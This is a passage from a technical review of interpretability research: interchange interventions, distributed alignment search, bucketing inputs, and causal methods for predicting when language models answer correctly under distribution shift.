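| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | False |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

One explanation is that *h₁* holds *P*, *h₂* holds *Q*, and the last step checks whether both are true. We can test this with the second row as the base and the fourth as the source. In the algorithm, copying *P* from the source makes both statements true, so the output should become "true". In the network, copying *h₁* replaces −0.34 with 0.60 and leaves *h₂* at 0.94. The explanation fails because the sum is 1.54 and the network still outputs "false".

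Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Four bases and four sources give 16 interventions on *h₁*, and only the one above fails, so the IIA is 15/16, or 94%. *h₂* has the same IIA. But 12 of the 16 interventions on *h₁* are easy to pass because the algorithm predicts no change in the answer. Of the four that should change it, three succeed, or 75%. IIA therefore depends heavily on which interventions the researcher includes.

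### Finding where the network holds a variable

In this example, the algorithm is right and the alignment is wrong. Each hidden number mixes *P* and *Q*, but a rotation by 20 degrees separates them again:

*y₁* = 0.94*h₁* + 0.34*h₂* = *P*

*y₂* = −0.34*h₁* + 0.94*h₂* = *Q*

The equalities are exact before rounding. In these coordinates, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Copying *y₁* from the source changes the base to (1, 1). Rotating back gives *h₁* = 0.60 and *h₂* = 1.28, and the network outputs "true", matching the algorithm's output. With *y₁* and *y₂* as the locations, every intervention succeeds, so the IIA is 100%.

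Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same 2023 paper, learns such a rotation from examples:

1. Choose a layer and a variable in the algorithm, and start with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activations.
2. Rotate the activations for a base and a source, copy a fixed number of the new coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the network finish its computation.
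3. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction and adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the mismatch.
4. Repeat for many pairs of inputs. The network's own weights never change.

The researcher has to choose how many coordinates to copy, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns this number too. The coordinates that are not copied can hold other variables or activity that doesn't affect the output. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a separate subspace for such activity.

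Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs either both match or both differ. DAS found locations for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" with an IIA of 100%. They also tested a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another. DAS found a location for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", again with an IIA of 100%. Even this perfect score did not establish what the location represented. Closer analysis showed that it held the identities of the two words and no separate record of the relation between them.

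### From a single score to a set of inputs

Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. An explanation with an IIA of 70% might hold completely for most inputs and fail for the rest, or it might fail occasionally on all of them. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues therefore looked for the largest set of inputs on which an explanation holds without exception. They treated each input as a point in a graph and linked two inputs if swaps between them succeeded in both directions. The explanation holds throughout a set if every two inputs in it are linked, and such a set is called a clique.

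In the small network above, with *h₁* and *h₂* as the locations, five of the six pairs of inputs are linked. The exception is the pair used in the example, (0, 1) and (1, 1). The largest cliques therefore contain three of the four inputs, and each leaves out either (0, 1) or (1, 1).

The 2021 study compared two networks that judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "some" and "not every", so an algorithm could work out the answer phrase by phrase. A network built on BERT, a pretrained language model, answered 88.5% of test examples correctly, and an LSTM, an older type, answered 46.3% correctly. For each step of the algorithm, such as finding the relation between the two sentences' object phrases, Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly and tested all one million ordered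 pairs of them. For BERT alone, this took 154 sets of interventions, averaging over an hour each.

Geiger and colleagues counted a clique only if the explanation predicted that at least one swap within it would change the answer. The largest cliques covered a substantial share of the examples for almost every step in BERT but were much smaller in the LSTM. BERT, the more accurate network, thus followed the algorithm on more inputs. However, the two networks differ in many other ways, and comparing them doesn't show which of BERT's own answers are more reliable.

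Requiring a perfect clique is also too strict for most purposes, because a single failed swap excludes an input. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, relaxed the requirement by letting different explanations apply to different inputs. They trained GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. Their explanations differed in how far the addition had progressed at a given layer. Up to layer 4, DAS could locate the three numbers separately, and by layer 11, it could locate only the total. Between those layers, no informative explanation held for every input. Among the partial sums, the first number plus the second fitted best, probably because the model reads from left to right and can't see the third number while it processes the second.

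To combine explanations, Pîslar and colleagues assign each input to one of them. Inputs that none can handle go to a trivial explanation, which holds that the layer contains the final answer and makes no claim about intermediate steps. They call the share of inputs with a nontrivial explanation the strength of the combination, and its IIA the faithfulness. The user chooses a minimum faithfulness, and a greedy procedure then tries to explain as many inputs as possible:

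1. For each explanation, rank the unassigned inputs by how many of their swaps succeed.
2. Add inputs in that order until the next one would push the group's average success rate below the minimum.
3. Keep the largest group that any explanation achieves, remove its inputs, and start again with the rest.

The second task was to evaluate 64 short true-or-false expressions. At a faithfulness of 100%, no single explanation covered more than half of them, but one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At 80%, every explanation covered all 64, alone or combined. A user who tolerates some failures can thus explain more inputs, but with a weaker guarantee about each.

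Part of the gain from combining explanations is automatic. The procedure starts with the largest group that any one explanation can cover and then adds others, so a combination can't cover less than its best member. The procedure also checks swaps only within each group. Success there could mean that the network switches between ways of computing, or that it uses one gradual process that each explanation happens to fit in places.

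### Sorting inputs into buckets

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, test a single explanation at a time and add a classifier that can place new inputs without further interventions. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Choose a task the model performs reliably, and discard every input that it answers wrongly.
2. Use DAS or a similar method to find a location for one variable. An IIA that is well above chance but far from perfect is a reason to continue.
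3. Swap the contents of that location between every two remaining inputs, in both directions. Link the two inputs if the output matches the explanation's prediction both times.
4. Find a large group of inputs in which nearly every pair shares a link. Call it a target bucket, remove it from the graph, and repeat up to a preset number of buckets. The leftover inputs form the last bucket.
5. Train a classifier to predict which bucket an input belongs to.

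"Nearly every pair" means a density of at least 0.98, where density is the share of possible links that are present. A perfect clique has a density of 1. A bucket of 100 inputs has 4,950 possible links, so up to 99 can be missing.

No fast method is known for finding the largest clique in general, so Li and colleagues use a greedy search. It starts with the input that has the most links and repeatedly adds the input that keeps the density highest, stopping when any addition would lower the density below 0.98. It repeats this from each of the next nine best-connected inputs and returns the largest bucket found. Ten inputs have 45 possible links, so one missing link would lower the density to 0.978. The first ten members must therefore form a clique, and the search can accept missing links only after that. It may miss a larger bucket, but any bucket it returns meets the threshold.

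The classifier can use either human-supplied descriptions of the input or features from inside the model. For the internal version, Li and colleagues used sparse features, the same kind of rewritten activations that EleutherAI tried on the quirky models. A logistic regression adds up the weighted features, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They trained it on 80% of the inputs and tested it on the rest to check whether the buckets reflect a real boundary or only the particular sample of inputs in the graph.

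### Three experiments

Li and colleagues applied the procedure to three models:

| Task | Model | Explanation over all inputs | Where it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate a logical formula | GPT-2 small | IIA about 78% | Separately within two sets of inputs |
| Find an entry in a list of ten | Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 24% of pairs linked | Entries near the start or end |
| Name the language of a city | Llama-3.1-8B | IIA 14.3%, about 10% of pairs linked | English-speaking cities and Spanish-speaking cities |

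In the first task, the model saw six symbols and evaluated the formula "(*a* and *b*) or *c*", in which each letter stood for whether a particular pair of symbols matched or differed. The model was right 99.7% of the time. (Li and colleagues give the number of training examples as 20,000 in one place and 2,048 in another.) Li and colleagues deliberately started with an explanation that had only one variable, the final answer. DAS located this variable almost perfectly near the end of the computation, but its IIA was only about 78% at an earlier point.

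The buckets at that earlier point divided the inputs by whether "*a* and *b*" was true. When "*a* and *b*" is false, the answer is the same as *c*, so a location that holds only *c* appears to hold the answer. When it is true, the answer is "true" whatever *c* is, so swapping *c* cannot change it. A rough calculation supports this reading. If the location holds only *c* and each letter is true half the time, a swap fails only when *c* is false in the source and "*a* and *b*" differs between source and base. That happens for 1/2 × 3/8 of pairs, or 19%, which would give an IIA of 81%.

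Li and colleagues then made "*a* and *b*" a separate variable and repeated the procedure at a still earlier location, where the buckets divided the inputs by *a*. Starting from the answer alone, they had recovered the structure of the formula in two rounds. They use bucketing mainly to improve explanations in this way.

The second task used lists of ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled the cup?" The explanation was that the model finds the position of the right sentence in the list and then looks up the name there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already checked each position and found that this explanation holds at the ends of the list but breaks down in the middle. Li and colleagues tested all pairs among 512 correctly answered prompts, and their search found the same pattern without using position information. The target bucket contained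 mostly questions about the first three sentences and the last one.

They then compared two classifiers. The first assigned prompts by position alone, and the bucket it selected had an IIA of 90% and a density of 81%. The second used internal features, and its bucket had an IIA of 98% and a density of 97%. Density is lower than IIA because a link requires both directions to succeed. The model's internal state therefore contained information, beyond position, about where the explanation holds. Bucket size also matters, since a classifier can raise its IIA by selecting fewer prompts.

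For the third task, Li and colleagues looked for the part of Llama's internal state that holds the language spoken in a city. They used a version of DAS trained so that a swap would change the language in the model's answer without changing its answers about the city's country, continent, time zone and coordinates. On new pairs of cities, the IIA was only 14.3%. Bucketing produced one group of mostly English-speaking cities and one of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. The other languages formed a mixed group with a very low IIA. A classifier on internal features reproduced this division with 90% accuracy.

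The 98% is weaker evidence than it looks, because when both cities are English-speaking, the explanation predicts that the answer will stay "English". A location with no influence on the answer would pass that test every time and fail whenever the languages differed, so it would produce much the same buckets. Li and colleagues conclude that the method separated a few large language groups but lost the finer information needed for swaps between languages. That may be right, but the bucket scores alone can't rule out that the location has very little effect on the answer. The 2021 requirement that some swaps within a clique should change the answer would help, because a bucket of only English-speaking cities could not meet it.

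### Whether the buckets say anything about reliability

The procedure starts by discarding wrong answers, so every bucket has 100% precision by construction. Pîslar and colleagues' groups also have 100% precision, in their case because GPT-2 small solved both tasks perfectly. The buckets show where an explanation holds, but since precision does not vary between groups, none of these groupings can improve the reliability estimates.

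The filter suits Li and colleagues' purpose because it prevents them from blaming an explanation for the model's own mistakes. But "well-interpreted" doesn't mean "trustworthy", and "under-interpreted" doesn't mean "suspect", as the list task shows. Gemma answered more than 98% of the questions correctly before any filtering. Even if all ten positions were equally common and every error concerned the six middle ones, Gemma would still have answered about 97% of the questions about those six correctly. The model presumably finds the middle entries in a way that works well on these prompts but that the positional explanation doesn't describe.

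A further experiment could test whether an input's bucket is related to the accuracy of the model's answer. Researchers would build the buckets and train the classifier on correct answers as before, then apply it to new inputs, including those the model gets wrong. They would compare accuracy between buckets and check whether any difference remains among answers with the same confidence score.

The existing tasks are too easy for this. At 99.7% accuracy, 1,000 new answers would include about three errors. A harder version, perhaps with longer lists or unfamiliar wording, would produce more errors, but the distribution shift might also affect the classifier. The classifier was also trained without any wrong answers. It has to put each wrong answer in some bucket, and nothing in its training makes it favor the poorly explained bucket for errors.

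The experiment should still use the classifier rather than new swaps. Scoring a swap requires the algorithm's answer, and a researcher who has an algorithm that solves the task doesn't need the network. A classifier based on internal features uses only the network's activations, so it could work on tasks where nobody knows the answer in advance. The next section covers research that uses causal tools to predict correctness directly.

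### When several explanations fit the same network

A more basic objection is that the explanation behind a grouping may not be the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions so that they could check every candidate explanation instead of searching for a good one. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

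Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on this network, and each achieved a perfect IIA at several locations. They call two explanations incompatible if both aim to explain the same behavior by the same kind of simplification but propose different algorithms or locations. Many incompatible explanations therefore had a perfect IIA. The researchers found the same problem with the opposite strategy, which first looks for a part of the network that reproduces its behavior and then tries to interpret it.

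This weakens one of Li and colleagues' conclusions. They write that GPT-2 small computes "(*a* and *b*) or *c*" and not the equivalent formula "(*a* or *c*) and (*b* or *c*)". Their evidence is that they could locate the first formula's intermediate steps. But their published alignment maps cover only those steps, and Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that a search for "*a* or *c*" might have succeeded too.

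Restricting an explanation to a subset of inputs, as bucketing does, can make the problem worse. Suppose a researcher tests the small network from the start of this section on only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), and copies the entire hidden layer in each swap. The explanation that the hidden layer as a whole holds *P* and the network ignores *Q* then has an IIA of 100%, and so does the explanation that the layer holds *Q* and the network ignores *P*. Both are false, as testing on (1, 0) and (0, 1) would show. So a bucket with a high IIA may contain inputs that share a mechanism, or inputs that are too similar to show that the explanation is wrong.

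Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. The pragmatic one is that an explanation has to be useful for predicting or controlling the network but doesn't have to be unique. Those who want a unique explanation, perhaps because they think understanding requires one, could adopt stricter criteria than IIA. Researchers could also require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. Some philosophers of science accept that one system can have many valid explanations. But Méloux and colleagues point out that such explanations usually coexist because they serve different goals or simplify in different ways, and their experiments held both the goal and the type of simplification constant.

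The pragmatic reply is the most convincing one for a user who wants to know which predictions to trust. If a bucket's precision on new labeled cases is reliably higher than that of other predictions with the same confidence, the user benefits whether or not the explanation behind it is unique. The reply is weaker when the inputs change, because two explanations can agree on every input tested so far but differ on new ones. The user would then need new labeled cases to find out which buckets are still reliable.

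## Predicting correctness by checking whether the usual mechanism ran

Bucketing discards wrong answers at the start, so its groups can't differ in precision. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) kept the wrong answers and used the same causal tools to predict which answers were wrong. They assume that a model that consistently gets a task right must have a systematic way of solving it, such as computing a particular intermediate value and deriving the answer from it. If the model does the same on a new input, its answer is more likely to be right than if it reached the answer some other way.

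The premise matters most under distribution shift. If the currency sign in an arithmetic question changes, a systematic solution should still work, but a feature that merely correlated with correct answers on the old prompts may no longer predict them.

### Copying the variable into verified examples

The main method, counterfactual simulation, requires an algorithm that explains the model's correct answers on ordinary prompts. It works as follows:

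1. Collect verified examples, which are inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Use DAS on these examples to find the part of the internal state that holds one of the algorithm's variables.
3. Run the model on the test input, and copy the contents of that part into the model's run on a verified example.
4. Check whether the new output is the one the algorithm predicts, and repeat with other verified examples.

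With *k* verified examples, the score for a test input *x* is

*f*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ **1**[*yᵢ* = *yᵢ**],

where *yᵢ* is the output of the *i*-th verified run after the copying, *yᵢ** is the output the algorithm predicts, and **1**[…] is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The method needs several verified examples because the output *Y* depends on both the variable *V* and the rest of the internal state, the background *B*. Each example supplies a different background, so the average estimates *P*(*Y*|*V*) = E_*B*[*P*(*Y*|*V*, *B*)]. A high score means that the copied value determines the output almost regardless of the background.

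One of the tasks is to decide whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The algorithm checks that the price is above the lower bound and below the upper one, and outputs "yes" if both checks pass. Suppose the model has answered "yes" to a test question, which implies that both passed. To test the lower check, the researcher copies it into verified runs in which the price was too low, such as $3 for a range of $5 to $9. To test the upper check, they copy it into runs in which the price was too high, such as $12. If both checks passed on the test input, each copy should turn a "no" into a "yes". This invented example uses ten runs of each kind and a range of 5 to 9 lira:

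| Test question and what happened inside the model | Answer | Lower check: runs that turn to "yes" | Upper check: runs that turn to "yes" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 lira, both checks pass | "Yes", right | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.95 |
| 12 lira, upper check fails but a later step ignores it | "Yes", wrong | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.50 |
| 12 lira, upper check passes by mistake | "Yes", wrong | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1.00 |

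When the test answer is "no", exactly one check should have failed, because a price can't be both too low and too high. The researcher copies each check into runs where both checks passed. Only copying the failed check should change the answer to "no".

The last row of the table shows that the method can miss a wrong value in the variable. The expected output comes from the model's own answer, so the score measures only whether the answer follows from the variable. The method can therefore predict correctness only if wrong answers usually come with a weak or garbled variable, or with a later step that doesn't use it.

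The count also requires a rule for extracting the answer from the generated text. Huang and colleagues tried a version that uses the probabilities of the first few expected words instead of such a rule. Averaged over all the altered prompts described below, its AUC-ROC was 0.81, compared with 0.86 for the count.

### Reading the variable without copying it

Value probing avoids the repeated runs. The researcher trains a linear classifier on verified examples to read the variable's value from the part of the internal state that DAS found. For a new input, the score is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely value, so 98% for "above the lower bound" is a score of 0.98. Huang and colleagues expect low scores when the state lies between the regions for different values or outside all of them. The second expectation is doubtful when there are only two values, because a linear classifier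 becomes more confident the farther a state lies from the boundary between them, however unusual the state is.

A correctness probe, by contrast, needs examples of both right and wrong answers. The four methods compare as follows for an answer of *N* tokens (words or parts of words) and *K* verified examples. A forward pass is one run of the network, which normally produces one token.

| Method | Learns from wrong answers | Needs a located variable | Forward passes per answer |
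|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | No | No | *N* |
| Correctness probe | Yes | No | 0.5 to *N* |
| Value probing | No | Yes | 0.5 to *N* |
| Counterfactual simulation | No | Yes | *N* × *K* |

For the price questions, Huang and colleagues used up to 98 tokens of the answer. With 16 verified examples, counterfactual simulation would take 1,568 passes per answer, compared with 98 for a confidence score. They did not run it on a 70-billion-parameter model because it would have taken too much computation. Probes and value probing need less computation because they can stop partway through the first pass.

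Learning only from correct answers helps when errors are rare. But the researchers often chose the layers and the size of the copied part by maximizing AUC-ROC on a validation set in which half the answers were wrong. A user with no wrong answers would have to rely on settings from earlier research.

### Five tasks and ten changes to the prompts

Huang and colleagues mainly tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta released in 2024. They used algorithms from earlier research for five tasks and made two changes to the prompts for each:

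| Task | Correct behavior | Variable | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range | Decide whether a price is between two bounds | The two checks | Lira signs; typos |
| Names | Output the name that appears only once in a sentence | Position of that name | Chinese names; new wording |
| Cities | Name the country a city is in | Country | Template in another language; examples only from Suriname |
| Multiple choice (MMLU, 57 subjects) | Choose the right option | Position of the chosen option | Labels such as "Alfa" and "Bravo"; a distracting fifth option |
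| Unlearning | Follow an instruction not to recognize passages from *Harry Potter* | Whether to refuse | Longer passages; new wording |

The changes left the tasks the same but lowered the model's accuracy. On the name task, for example, accuracy fell from 98% to 83% with Chinese names and to 71% with new wording. The researchers trained every method on the original prompts and then tested it on sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. For most tasks, they used 2,048 examples for training and 1,024 for testing, and repeated the experiment on three random samples.

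They tried four versions of the confidence score, combining two ways of choosing the tokens to count with two softmax temperatures. (Dividing the raw scores by a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme.) The confidence column gives the best of the four for each change, and the probe column gives the result for a correctness probe at the prompt's last token.

| Change | Confidence, best version | Last-token probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
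|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range: lira signs | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Price range: typos | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.875 |
| Names: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Names: new wording | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.805 | 0.815 |
| Cities: another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Cities: Suriname examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice: new labels | 0.761 | 0.784 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
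| Multiple choice: distractor | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Unlearning: longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Unlearning: new wording | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was best on eight of the ten changes. Its clearest advantage was on Chinese names, where it separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Some of its other advantages were small. With typos in the price questions, for example, the gap between counterfactual simulation and value probing was far smaller than the variation in either method's results between samples.

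Huang and colleagues report a 13.84% improvement in average AUC-ROC over earlier methods. This appears to mean percentage points, because counterfactual simulation averages 0.862 over the ten changes and the best single version of the confidence score averages 0.723. If a user knew the best version for each change in advance, confidence would average 0.767 and the lead would shrink to about 10 points. But a user who picked the version that did best on each task's original prompts would get only about 0.70.

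Part of the gain comes from the location of the features. A correctness probe averaged 0.714 on the last token and 0.781 on the locations DAS identified. Value probing averaged 0.745, so knowing where the variable is did not make every method reliable.

The advantage of counterfactual simulation also depended on the size of the shift. In further tests on the city task, each prompt gave two example cities from one country and then asked about a city elsewhere. With Vietnamese examples, accuracy was 89%, and the best confidence score and counterfactual simulation were nearly tied at 0.933 and 0.932. A user whose inputs had changed only slightly would have gained nothing from the extra computation. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% (the main results give 78%), and confidence dropped to 0.739 while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

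### Where simpler methods did better

On the original prompts, the causal method had no general advantage:

| Task, original prompts | Confidence, best version | Last-token probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Names | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Cities | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.908 |
| Multiple choice | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| Unlearning | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.919 |

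An ordinary probe beat counterfactual simulation on three of the five tasks. On multiple choice, the confidence score also beat it (0.810 against 0.785), and that score needs no training and no knowledge of the mechanism. Huang and colleagues suggest that simulation did worse there because the questions cover many subjects and share only their format. The algorithm describes how the model turns a chosen option into a letter, but not how it chooses the option, so a model that picks the wrong option for lack of knowledge can still turn it into the matching letter.

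Confidence also did better than the causal method on longer *Harry Potter* passages, scoring 0.931 against 0.860, when it counted only the tokens that contained the answer. The version that counted the first few tokens scored only 0.626 on those passages. On passages of the original length, however, the answer-token version had scored slightly lower than the first-few-tokens version, 0.664 against 0.682, and it fell to 0.491, about chance, when the wording changed. So the model's output probabilities contained a better signal than the causal method found, but a user would have had no good reason to pick the right version beforehand.

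### Wrong answers by the usual route and right answers by another

A model can use its usual mechanism and still be wrong, as when a check in the price-range task passes by mistake. In the city task, a model that has learned the wrong country for a city may represent that country as clearly as it would the right one. The copied value would then carry over to every verified example, and the wrong answer would get a high score. Counterfactual simulation scored above 0.9 on this task, so such mistakes can't have been very common there. They could be more common where the training text repeats a popular error.

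For the name task, Huang and colleagues write that the expected position can come from either the model's answer or the test input. Taking it from the input means using the correct answer, which is the position of the unrepeated name. If the 0.997 for Chinese names was obtained that way, part of the result reflects information that a user wouldn't have on a task without a known solution.

A model can also reach a right answer by an unusual route. In the price-range task, Huang and colleagues noticed that the model may answer "no" as soon as the lower check fails, without doing the upper one. The answer is right, but the place where the upper check should be may contain nothing meaningful, so a strict test of both variables could mark the answer as suspect. Gemma's correct answers about the middle of the list are another example.

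*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) separates two of these cases for yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. On one set of questions, it reports that a probe recovered the right answer from the model's internal state about 97% of the time, while the model's output was right only about half the time. A model can therefore have the right value internally and still give a wrong answer. It can also give a right answer with no matching internal signal, and accuracy alone can't distinguish that answer from a right answer that has the signal.

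Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behavior, which is a stronger claim than the premise requires. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) gives evidence against that claim from a population of small models. Certain attention-head patterns predicted whether a model would apply a hierarchical rule to unfamiliar inputs, even when causal tests suggested that the patterns worked against that rule. The study predicted how whole models generalize, not which answers were right, but it shows that a feature can be a useful sign of a behavior without helping to produce it.

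### What a user would need

Both causal methods require knowing the mechanism in advance. The algorithms for the five tasks came from years of earlier research, and finding a variable inside a model is difficult enough that *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition track devoted to it. DAS also assumes that the variable lies in a linear subspace, so it may miss variables that the model stores in a more complicated way.

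Huang and colleagues reply that automated tools could propose algorithms, and that a partial algorithm may be enough. They support the second point with the multiple-choice task, where the partial algorithm gave useful scores but beat both simpler methods on only one of the two changes and lost to both on the original prompts. The city task is better evidence. Its algorithm specifies only that the model retrieves a country and then outputs it, and omits the hard part, which is the fact itself.

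A variable that strongly controls the output may still predict correctness poorly. On the original prompts, places with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but this relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Under distribution shift, some places in early layers predicted correctness poorly despite having strong causal effects. Huang and colleagues think the model computes the values at these places easily, whether or not its final answer is correct. A variable helps detect errors only if its value tends to be wrong when the answer is wrong.

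Copying might also push the network into a state that no real input produces, and we could then learn little from the output about how the network normally works. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) checked this for three kinds of intervention in the language model Gemma 3 and found that the altered activations stayed close to the normal range. That is reassuring, but those interventions differed from this one, and copying from a very unusual test input could disturb the activations more.

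The test sets were balanced between right and wrong answers, but the model was right 96% of the time with longer *Harry Potter* passages, so even a fairly good detector would raise mostly false alarms on them. Huang and colleagues also removed up to 10% of the answers because their rules could not classify them as right or wrong, but a user would still have to deal with such answers. They tested each score on its own, so it is unclear how much the causal score helps tell right answers from wrong ones when the model's confidence is the same.

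### A test on judging computer programs

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) is the closest thing to an independent test, though in a different domain. It adapts both causal methods to language models that check their own code. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b wrote programs and then answered yes or no when asked whether each program was correct. The researchers ran the programs on tests to find out which answers were right. With passing and failing programs weighted equally, the models were right only 57% to 74% of the time, so there was plenty of room for a method that could pick out the reliable answers.

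No one has a step-by-step algorithm for how a model judges code, so Campos and colleagues assumed just one variable, the model's internal assessment of whether the program is correct. They used DAS to find a six-dimensional subspace such that copying its contents from one run to another also transferred the verdict. They then trained each method on programs in one language and tested it on the other two, using Python, C++ and Java:

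| Method | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Correctness probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |

The results for Qwen3-Coder resemble the original ones. The probe was as good as the causal methods in a familiar language, but its performance dropped more when the language changed. Value probing beat the better of the two simpler methods by 0.042 on average, with a 95% margin of error of 0.021. For gpt-oss, neither causal method had a significant lead.

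The methods had more difficulty when the type of problem changed. Campos and colleagues trained them on programming puzzles and tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries. For Qwen3-Coder, the two causal methods and the probe all scored slightly below 0.5, while confidence scored 0.552. When the training and test tasks were swapped, the causal methods scored 0.680 and 0.695, close to the 0.669 for confidence. When the goal was to predict whether the program itself worked, rather than whether the verdict was right, the causal methods did not beat the best simpler method under a change of language.

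The causal methods' advantage on Qwen3-Coder came mainly from identifying problems on which the model's verdicts were often wrong. Among programs written for the same problem, all the trained methods were equally poor at ranking right verdicts above wrong ones, with an AUC-ROC of about 0.62 in new languages. The causal methods are therefore useful for deciding which problems need more testing, but the result is weak evidence that they can detect when the usual mechanism has failed on a particular program.

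Campos and colleagues found that the choice of subspace mattered. In new languages, value probing scored 0.70 to 0.75 in the subspace that DAS had found, but only 0.48 to 0.61 in three random six-dimensional subspaces. For Qwen3-Coder, the copying in counterfactual simulation took 16 extra forward passes per program and did no better than reading the same subspace. In the original experiments, copying had worked much better than reading, perhaps because most of those tasks had an intermediate variable distinct from the answer.

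High IIA was again a poor guide to how well value probing would score. In some layers of gpt-oss, copying transferred the verdict 91% to 95% of the time, but value probing scored just 0.52 to 0.58 in new languages. In two earlier layers, copying transferred the verdict only 54% to 64% of the time, and value probing scored 0.56 to 0.68. A subspace can control a verdict without containing information about whether it is right.

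### Other successors

No one appears to have published an independent repeat of the original five tasks. A repeat would be fairly easy because the prompts are public. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OOD-Prediction* lists 142,805 of them, each labeled by whether the model answered correctly.

Other researchers have predicted errors using circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that can reproduce a behavior. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains a model further so that a behavior depends on a smaller circuit, then scores each input by how strongly that circuit favors one answer, to predict where the original model is wrong. Across 11 combinations of task and model, the median AUC-ROC was 0.894, compared with 0.645 for an equally small circuit from the unmodified model. Keeping the 70% of inputs with the highest scores raised accuracy from 78.1% to 91.1%. Per 1,000 inputs, that would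 remove about 157 of 219 errors but also withhold about 143 right answers. However, these figures only compare circuits with each other, not with the model's own confidence. A larger circuit from the unmodified model, with up to 500 times as many connections, often predicted errors even better.

Two other methods apply the idea to whole models. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) uses only models' weights to rank them by how well they should perform under a distribution shift. *Inside-Out* uses circuits to choose between image models and to monitor them after deployment. Either could help a user decide which model to trust, but neither ranking separates one model's good predictions from its bad ones.

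*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict which of a model's right answers are robust. For each olympiad-level mathematics problem that the model solves, mathematicians write a template that generates variants with different numbers or other changes. Competitors use the model's behavior and internal state to predict whether it will also solve the variants. This tests for right answers that came from a fragile method, which a correctness label can't reveal. On a small sample with one model, a probe predicted robustness with 58% accuracy, and a classifier based on the model's confidence during its reasoning reached 69%. Guessing gives 50%. The two accuracies varied between test folds by about 8 and 10 points respectively. Both methods are only the organizers' starting points, and neither uses a causal mechanism.

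## Sorting factual answers into recall, rules of thumb and guesses

Counterfactual simulation requires a separate algorithm for each task. For factual questions, researchers have tried a coarser division that doesn't need one. A language model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it learned where she was born, or because her name sounds Swedish. The answer is right either way, but a rule based on names would also give Sweden as the birthplace of Tove Jansson, a Swedish-speaking author born in Helsinki.

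### Four types of prediction

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the Lindgren example. Their recipe, PrISM, collects examples of four types of prediction:

| Type | What the model does | How PrISM finds examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generic language modeling | Continues a text without completing a fact | Wikipedia sentences whose next word is not a name or number |
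| Guesswork | Gives the right kind of answer, such as a place, but not consistently | Real subjects; the answer does not recur when the prompt changes wording |
| Heuristics recall | Follows a rule of thumb | Invented names; the answer recurs and matches one known bias |
| Exact fact recall | Retrieves a memorized fact | Well-known subjects; the answer recurs, matches no known bias and is correct |

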